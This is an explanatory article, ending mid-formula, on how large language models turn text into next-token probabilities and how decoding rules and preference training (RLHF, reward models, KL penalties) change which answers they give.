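# How large language models choose their outputs: next-token prediction, preference training and added weighting

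## How a language model turns text into probabilities for the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chatbots run on such networks. To produce an answer, software around the network picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots also answer politely, decline some requests, and lean towards certain phrasings and opinions. This behaviour seems to require more than prediction, which raises the question of whether a separate layer also gives some candidates more weight than others.

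"A separate preference or weighting layer" can mean at least three things. It can mean a module inside the network that scores candidate answers and promotes the better ones. If an open model (one whose parameters, the learned numbers inside the network, anyone can download) had such a module, it would appear in the published code. It can also mean a change that training made to the parameters. In that case the network has no extra part, but its existing parts compute different probabilities, and comparing the model before and after the training would show the change. Or it can mean software that runs around the network, such as a filter that blocks a finished answer or a program that lowers the probability of certain words. Inspecting the network would not reveal this software. Readers can easily take a "yes" to one of these meanings as a "yes" to the others. To keep them apart, it helps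 to know what the network computes before any training on preferences and without any extra software.

### From text to vectors

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A small program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before it reaches the network. GPT-3's tokenizer, for instance, splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". The list, or vocabulary, has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). Each entry has its own vector, a row of a few hundred numbers in a small model and thousands or more in a large one.

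So a text of five tokens enters the network as five vectors, one per position. What happens next depends on the architecture, and nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer, a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in a way that most later work on the insides of these models has adopted. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes that vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one layer in a single line:

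vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Predicting the next token after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" requires information about the title, and attention is the operation that can carry it to the position of "is". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

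Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It has only the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns vectors back into scores for tokens. Its only input is the current token, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows that one in the training text. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding layers lets the network use far more context, and in far more elaborate ways, but the output is still a set of scores for possible next tokens.

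### From vectors to probabilities

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives the matrix's dimensions in a small model as 768 by 50,257, or about 38.6 million numbers. That model reuses the table that turned tokens into vectors at the start, with its rows and columns swapped. The multiplication produces scores for every position in the text, but only those at the last position are used to predict the next token.

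These scores are called logits. As Aboulalaâ points out, each logit is the inner product of two vectors, one summarising the context and one representing the candidate token. The model multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so a token scores high when its vector lines up with the context's. This also lets a model handle sentences nobody has written before, because contexts that call for similar continuations end up with nearby vectors, and what the network learned about one in training applies to the others.

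Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

P(token *v*) = exp(logit of *v*) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107.

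| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Probability if B's logit rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.468 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.468 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.063 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged. The last column shows the effect of adding 1 to B's logit alone, which multiplies B's odds against every other token by *e*. B becomes as probable as A, and both A and C lose probability although their logits are unchanged. Anything that favours one token over another before the pick, whether a pattern in the training text, a later round of training or outside software, has to change the differences between logits.

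The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. Aboulalaâ objects to the common phrase that a model "predicts the next best word" because the network outputs "a measure, not a point", meaning the whole distribution rather than a single best word. Every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero, however absurd it would be in context.

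### The loop that writes the answer

Each token of the answer takes one forward pass, a single run through the network from tokens to probabilities. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates two passes with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The first pass gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks a token, a choice that usually involves chance. If it picks "all", it appends the word to the text and the network runs again on the longer text, this time giving "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.22. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

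A language model also answers questions by continuing the text, and has no separate mode for answering. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". "Charles" is then a very probable next token, and once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes very probable as well.

Since every pass takes in all the tokens so far, the probabilities multiply. The chance of a whole text is the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

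P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Under the chain rule of probability, the exact probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. In the textbook example, the chance that the text continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. So the model in a sense assigns a probability to every complete answer it could give, and one could rank answers by that number. But the generation loop never computes it, and the network never compares two finished answers.

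A model can give the same answer in different words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each is a different token sequence with its own probability. The probability that the model answers Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that give that answer, and no single pass contains that sum either.

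Text diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Gemini Diffusion, refine all positions of a passage together over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) includes these models in its survey.

### Why the probabilities follow the frequencies of the text

Where do the 0.44 and the 0.33 come from? At the start the parameters are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. Developers then run the network over an enormous amount of text, between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens by the estimate that Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on post-training, gives for current models. At every position the network produces its distribution, the training program looks up which token actually came next, and it computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

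loss = −log P(the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.41 if the actual token had probability 0.665, and 2.41 if it had probability 0.09. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process on more text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

This procedure teaches the network to spread probability across the possible continuations according to how often each occurs. Suppose one context occurs a thousand times in the training text, followed by A 665 times, B 245 times and C 90 times. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has an average loss of 0.83. A network that gives A 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has a very low loss on the 665 occasions when A follows but a very high loss on the other 335, so its average loss is 1.56, nearly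 twice as much. If it gave A a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite the first time B followed.

The general argument is short. The rate at which the loss changes as one nudges the logit of a token *v* is the probability the model gave to *v*, minus 1 if *v* was the actual next token and minus 0 if it was not. Averaged over all occurrences of the context, this comes to

(model's probability of *v*) − (share of occurrences in which *v* came next)

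Training pushes the logit down when the difference is positive and up when it is negative, and the push vanishes only when the two are equal. The logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only predicting the true frequencies minimises it on average. Aboulalaâ adds that it is essentially the only such rule that depends solely on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. For a context with the frequencies above, the network's logits would therefore settle at 2, 1 and 0, give or take a constant added to all three.

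Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once in real training text. The network therefore learns to estimate how often each token would follow a given context if that context occurred many times. It bases these estimates on similar contexts, and they may be wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues cite several earlier studies to support the view that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. For example, among tokens to which they give a probability of 70%, about 70% do come next. They argue that if a network were regularly overconfident in some simple, recognisable kind of situation, a small adjustment would lower its loss, and training should already have made it. They then tested whether models are also calibrated on the meaning of their answers, which nobody trains them to be. They sampled many answers to the same question, had another language model group them by meaning,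 and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated in this sense too, but the same models were not after further training.

Matching the frequencies one step at a time does not ensure that a page of output resembles a page of the training text. During training, the network always continues real text. Even if its own guess at position 10 was bad, at position 11 it gets the true tokens 1 to 10. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model writes, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors build up during generation as a result, and cites earlier measurements in which a model's uncertainty per token matched its loss at the beginning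 of a generated text but then rose as the text grew longer.

The other limit is that the loss doesn't measure whether text is true. If the training text repeats an error often enough, the error becomes the probable continuation, and the loss goes down when the network reproduces it. Aboulalaâ notes that a high probability means a continuation is typical, not that it is correct.

### The training text is itself a selection

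Developers' preferences shape a base model even before preference training, because developers choose the text it learns from. Lambert says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they train on.

Developers filter training text in ways that favour some kinds of writing over others. Jurafsky and Martin describe quality filters, classifiers that score each document and are often built to favour text resembling Wikipedia, books and particular websites. Other filters remove boilerplate and duplicates, so a passage that appeared on a thousand web pages may count only once. C4, a widely used collection of 156 billion tokens of English, leaves out code and sentences containing words from a blocklist. Safety filters are meant to remove toxic text, but their errors are uneven, and toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless writing by speakers of African American English.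 The available text is also skewed before any filtering, because authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it.

Each of these choices changes the frequencies that the network learns from the training text. In the earlier example, A follows the context 665 times in a thousand. If a quality filter happens to discard half the documents in which A follows, the trained network will give A a probability of about 0.50, and B's probability will rise from 0.245 to 0.37. Somebody's judgement about which documents are good has cut A's probability by a quarter, without any preference training or change to the architecture or loss function. If "weighting" means raising or lowering the chance of an answer, it begins with the choice of training text.

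### Base models and tuned models

Most people only ever use tuned models, which are base models that have been trained further in a stage called post-training. Lambert shows the difference with one prompt, the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to list other office-holders, such as Jeb Bush as governor of Florida in 2006 and John McCain as an Arizona senator. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, replies with a complete sentence naming Bush as president, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

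Both networks have the same layers and the same number of parameters, and both supply the same fact, but the base model continues the prompt as if it were the middle of a longer text, while the tuned model responds as if it were a question to be answered. *How language models are trained* (2026), from the University of New Mexico, shows a starker contrast between the base and tuned versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. Given the request "List three causes of World War I.", the base model produced something like a page from a homework-help site, with user names, user numbers and time stamps from November 2013, but no causes. This is a fairly reasonable continuation of that sentence on the web. Part of the contrast may come from the input rather than the parameters, because the base model got the bare prompt while the tuned model got it wrapped in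 chat markers.

Post-training normally leaves the model's architecture unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin list two stages after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference alignment, and both adjust the parameters that are already there. Some recipes also train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers, but it is used mainly in training and is not normally part of the model that people use.

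A built-in ranking layer would probably resemble the final layer of some other transformers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a common set-up in which the final matrix reduces the last vector to one number, with a positive number meaning "accept" and a negative one "reject". A layer like that could grade an answer. A language model's final matrix instead produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. It keeps that shape after post-training, with at most a few extra entries for chat markers, so the tuned model still outputs a next-token distribution, but with different probabilities from the base model's.

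Outsiders can check this only for open models, by comparing the files. The makers of the closed models behind the best-known chatbots have published papers about their methods, but the University of New Mexico notes that the exact training of any deployed model remains proprietary. For closed models, the claim therefore rests on analogy and on what the companies say.

The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less sharp than the terms suggest. Lambert remarks that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, an additional stage towards the end of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. A recent base model may therefore already behave somewhat like an assistant, so comparing it with a tuned model can understate how much deliberate shaping went into the tuned model.

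### Attention weights and expert gates

Two parts of the standard network compute values called weights, and readers looking for a preference layer often mistake one of these parts for it.

Attention weights and next-token probabilities both come from a softmax, but attention weights cover positions in the existing text, while next-token probabilities cover tokens that might come next. A transformer layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. At the last token of "So long and thanks for" (counting each word as one token), a head therefore has five weights, one for each word. The next-token distribution at the same point has one probability for each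 of about fifty thousand vocabulary entries.

Attention affects which token comes out. Elhage and colleagues show that in a transformer with a single attention layer, a head at the current token can attend to a particular earlier token and use it to change the probabilities of certain next tokens. But they also show that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it does with that information. A head may put nearly all its weight on a word and, through the information it moves, make that word less likely to appear again. A large attention weight on "thanks" therefore doesn't show by itself whether any answer is becoming more or less likely.

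Gates are part of mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a gate gives every expert a score, and the layer sends the token's vector to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs to the residual stream in proportion to their scores. This lets the model have a very large number of parameters while using only a fraction of them on any one token. Each expert contributes one term to the residual stream in one layer, and the layers above use other gates and experts. All of this happens before the final matrix computes logits for the candidate tokens, so the experts do not each propose an answer for the gate to choose from, as their name might suggest.

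Neither attention nor expert routing is designed to prefer certain answers, but training may have led them to contribute to such a preference. The parameters that determine which tokens an attention head attends to and which expert a gate selects are learned, and post-training can change them. If a model has come to favour certain answers, the computation responsible must take place in the attention heads, the experts and the vectors they add to. Finding it requires measurements on the trained network, because the architecture is the same whether or not the model has such a preference.

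## How one token is picked from those probabilities

A forward pass ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the software can append only one of them to the text. The decoding rule, which picks that token, belongs to the software around the network and has no learned parameters. People often say that a language model outputs the most likely next token. That is true of only one decoding rule, greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability:

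next token = the *v* for which P(*v*) is largest

The main alternative is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random and each token's chance equals its probability. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Greedy decoding gives A every time, while sampling gives A about two times in three, B about one time in four and C the rest. The difference grows as the output gets longer. If the top token had a probability of 0.665 at each of ten steps, sampling would pick it at all ten less than 2% of the time.

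### Temperature and cutoffs

Software can also reshape the distribution before it draws. Temperature, written *T*, divides every logit before the softmax:

P(token *v*) = exp(logit of *v* / *T*) / sum of exp(logit / *T*) over the whole vocabulary

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and a higher one narrows them. At 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and A becomes 7.4 times as likely as B, up from 2.7 times. As *T* approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

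Other settings remove tokens altogether. They keep a number of tokens from the top of the ranking, set the rest to zero, and divide each remaining probability by the total of those that remain. They differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the *k* tokens with the highest probabilities.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens for which the sum of P(*v*) is at least *p*.
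- Min-p keeps every token for which P(*v*) ≥ *m* × P(top token), where *m* is a fraction such as 0.1.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
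| Min-p, *m* = 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

With top-p at 0.9, A alone falls short of the threshold, but A and B together reach 0.910, so C is excluded. Min-p at 0.1 keeps C, because its probability of 0.090 is more than a tenth of A's 0.665.

Top-k and top-p agree here only because the example is small. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p because a fixed *k* suits some contexts and not others. Suppose 100 tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, as might happen where almost any noun would do. Top-k with *k* = 40 discards 60 tokens that are as likely as the ones it keeps, while top-p at 0.9 keeps 90. If instead one token has a probability of 0.97, top-k keeps 39 others as well, while top-p keeps only that one.

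The settings also interact, because software often applies the temperature before the cutoff. At a temperature of 2, A and B have a combined probability of only about 0.81, so top-p at 0.9 includes C again.

### The most likely token and the most likely sentence

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a two-token answer can begin with X, at a probability of 0.6, or with Y, at 0.4. Many tokens could follow X, and the most probable of them has a probability of 0.4. After Y, one token has a probability of 0.9. The most probable answer starting with X therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the one starting with Y. Greedy decoding picks X at the first step and cannot revise that choice, so it produces the less probable answer.

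Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends every partial text by every possible token, computes the total probability of each result and keeps the *k* most probable. With *k* = 2 it would keep both X and Y after the first step and find the 0.36 path after the second. With *k* = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding. Unlike the ordinary generation loop, beam search compares whole stretches of text, but only by their probability.

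A text with a poor enough start still drops out of the beam, so beam search often misses the most probable text too. One might expect a more thorough search to give better results. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, discuss evidence from machine translation that it gives worse ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne searched exactly in 2019, the most probable translation was the empty string in more than half of cases. (The rate tends to fall in larger models, though it often remains considerable.)

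Each added token multiplies a text's total probability by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to have lower totals. If the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and a good translation of 20 tokens averages 0.7 per token, the translation's total is about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty string's 0.001. Meister and colleagues argue that beam search works because it searches imperfectly. It discards texts that take one very improbable step, such as ending at once, even when they would have a higher total probability. The remaining texts tend to spread their improbability evenly over their words, which some linguists think is also how people prefer to speak.

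### Why the most probable text reads badly

Maximising probability goes wrong in another way in open-ended writing, where the input constrains the output less than it does in translation. Holtzman and colleagues made the classic measurements. They gave GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's open base model of 2019, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each decoding rule. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also computed its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens had a typical probability of about 1 in 12.

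| Text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, *k* = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A language model assigns far lower probability to human text than to the text that greedy decoding or beam search produces. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such loops continue because each occurrence of a phrase makes another more likely. This happened even with phrases the researchers chose at random.

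Plain sampling avoids the loops but sometimes picks tokens that make no sense. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but their combined probability is large enough to matter. If 2% of the probability at each step lies on senseless tokens, a 200-token text has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. Once one is in the text, the network has to continue from it. For the unicorn story, plain sampling produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Excluding these unlikely tokens with top-p brought perplexity close to the human figure without bringing the loops back.

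Top-p also came first on a score that combines human ratings with text statistics, at 0.97 against 0.94 for top-k with *k* = 640. The researchers mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in before scoring, because the score came out near zero for any rule that sets some tokens' probabilities to zero.

Human text is not the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so they wouldn't write a text made entirely of predictable words. The researchers expected larger models trained on the same objective to have the same problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the share of repetitive words in the training data strongly affects how badly a model degenerates, which points to a more mundane cause. Both explanations may be right. The loop rates in the table come from a small base model from 2019, so they can't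 be taken as rates for current chatbots.

### Why changing the rule often fails to restore variety

People complain more often that current models give the same answers than that they get stuck in loops. When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, the great majority of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile. Raising the temperature or loosening the cutoff often helps less than expected. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models to find out why.

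They separate two quantities. Validity is the share of probability that goes to acceptable answers. Diversity measures how evenly that share is spread over them:

diversity = exp(entropy over the valid answers) / number of valid answers

A model that named only four of the fifty US states, each equally often, would have a diversity of 4/50, or 0.08. Naming all fifty equally often would give a diversity of 1.

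Every cutoff described above keeps a top slice of the ranking, which helps only if the good tokens rank above the bad ones. To check this, the researchers made a model continue the same text with each of many candidate tokens, finished each version with greedy decoding, and had a language model, Qwen3.5-35B, score the results out of 10. In their main test they did this at three successive steps, taking every tenth token among the top 1,000 each time. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B both wrote and scored stories that began with "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a story that scored 10, and so did "Darth", at rank 35,007, which began a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle. A token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and a score of 7, below the pass mark of 9, so any cutoff that keeps "Darth" also keeps this worse token.

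Such losses compound over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a cutoff rule must discard a constant fraction of the valid continuations at many steps to keep its output valid, the share of valid texts it can still produce shrinks exponentially. For example, losing a tenth at each of 50 steps would leave about 0.5% of the valid texts.

To estimate how much variety ordinary sampling rules lose in practice, the researchers built an artificial rule that sampled only from tokens already judged valid. They used it for the first two tokens and generated the rest normally. They then scored how much the resulting texts differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the best score each ordinary rule could reach while keeping at least 80% of its output valid. The artificial rule scored 0.40, top-k 0.33, min-p 0.29, and both top-p and sampling without a cutoff 0.25.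 These figures vary by 0.11 to 0.15 either way, so the order of the rules is uncertain. The judge also agreed with human raters on only about 81% of 100 texts.

The other obstacle is the shape of the distribution. The researchers could compute exact answers here because they chose tasks where every valid answer is known. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. The researchers set the cutoff at each step using the number of valid tokens, but not which tokens were valid. Combined with the right temperature, this cutoff reached full validity and full diversity, so the valid tokens were all at the top of the ranking. No fixed *k*, *p* or *m* achieved this, because none matched the place where the valid tokens ended. In a harder task, generating random numbers whose sum had to meet a condition, even the cutoff based on the number of valid tokens fell short.

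Raising the temperature takes probability away from the leading answers, but much of it goes to the thousands of invalid tokens in the tail instead of the neglected valid ones. When models generated random digits, the conflict between validity and diversity grew worse as the sequence went from two digits to four. Larger models were only modestly better at ranking valid tokens first. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much each stage of training contributes to the narrow range of answers.

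### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding involves no chance, but real servers often give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

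The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, while (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to so large a number. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which the user cannot control. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits on a busy server and on a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab found that the normal forward pass repeats exactly when the whole batch is the same, so the differences do not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume.

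*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a tiny change in the logits matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, because it can then swap their order. After one swap, the network is continuing a different text, and the answers diverge. These changes also affect sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation in probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8.

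Instability depends heavily on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured instability roughly four to eleven times as high in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, as in the more precise float16. The paper reports that reasoning models are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning and change the final answer.

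Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not help, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, a widely used program for serving open models, has since added a deterministic mode based on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software more generally has begun to adopt the method.

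### Who sets the decoding rule

Anyone who runs an open model can choose any of these settings. Users of closed models can change only the settings the company exposes, and Anthropic has been restricting them. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Release Notes* that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept temperature or top-p but not both, and it kept that limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that any values a developer sends for them have no effect. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

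### Whether decoding is a preference

Decoding changes the chance of an answer, so it is weighting in the sense used here, but it is hard to call it a preference because the rules above ignore what a token means. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the token with a logit of 2 rises from 0.665 to 0.867 whether that token is "yes" or "no". This also explains the trouble with variety, since a rule that uses only probabilities cannot tell a rare good answer from a rare bad one. Some software raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens, for watermarking among other purposes, but that is a separate component with its own rule.

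Decoding can make a model's lean toward one answer look much stronger than it is. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Plain sampling produces "yes" six times in ten, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to about seven in ten, and greedy decoding produces "yes" every time. Someone who asks a closed model the same question ten times and gets ten identical answers cannot tell whether the probability was near 1 or the company's settings exaggerated a modest lead. In either case, the trained parameters produced the lead before decoding began.

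## How preference training changes the probabilities

Post-training can make some answers more likely by changing the probabilities a model learned in pretraining. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases: supervised fine-tuning, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning. The paper also explains why developers want a model to do more than match the frequencies of its training text. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but developers don't want it to state the misconception as fact in half of its answers.

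### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on next-token prediction, using a much smaller set of texts in which each request comes with a good answer. This teaches the model to answer a request instead of continuing it.

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the answer. It also uses far less text. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) reports that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, used about 250 million tokens at this stage after 2.49 trillion in pretraining, or roughly one for every ten thousand.

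A model at this stage still matches frequencies, but now those of answers that people wrote or chose as good examples. People have to produce these examples, and the examples don't show which of the model's own answers are bad. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. The next phase uses such judgements.

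### From comparisons to a reward model

The supervised model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

To turn these choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, an older model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score *r*, called its reward, and relates the scores to people's choices:

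P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is a softmax over two candidates. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement, which it represents as a small difference in reward. It is less suited to groups of people who want different things, because it gives each answer only one score. Korbak and colleagues remark that such diversity makes it doubtful that a single true reward exists.

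Nobody can observe the rewards directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It usually starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that reduces the last vector to one number. For each comparison, the training program computes

loss = log(1 + exp(reward of rejected answer − reward of preferred answer))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 point below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change it. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero.

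### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last phase, the model being tuned starts as another copy of the supervised model. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole answer. The training program then adjusts the tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers traditionally do this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

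Without a constraint, this process would push the model towards giving the single highest-scoring answer every time, because that maximises the average reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly, because the average reward does not depend on variety. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

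The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average of log(tuned probability / starting probability) over the answers that the tuned model gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and grows when the tuned model often gives answers that were improbable under the starting model. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by the number β. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model was trained on answers generated by the supervised model, so its scores are less accurate for answers unlike those.

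Some preference training methods also include next-token prediction. Dalvi describes an objective with a third term that trains the model to predict the pretraining text. This helps the model stay good at its original task while the other two terms change its answers.

PPO uses several networks at once: the model being tuned, a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the penalty, the reward model, and usually a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Users normally get only the tuned model, which is the starting network with changed parameters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, similarly describes the company's post-training as optimisation that adjusts the model's parameters so that its responses better fit the developers' preferences.

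### What the ideal tuned model looks like

Suppose training could set the probability of every whole answer freely. The probabilities that maximise the objective then follow from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For one prompt, let P₀(y) be the starting probability of answer *y*, P(y) its tuned probability and r(y) its reward. The objective is

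sum of P(y) × r(y) − β × sum of P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

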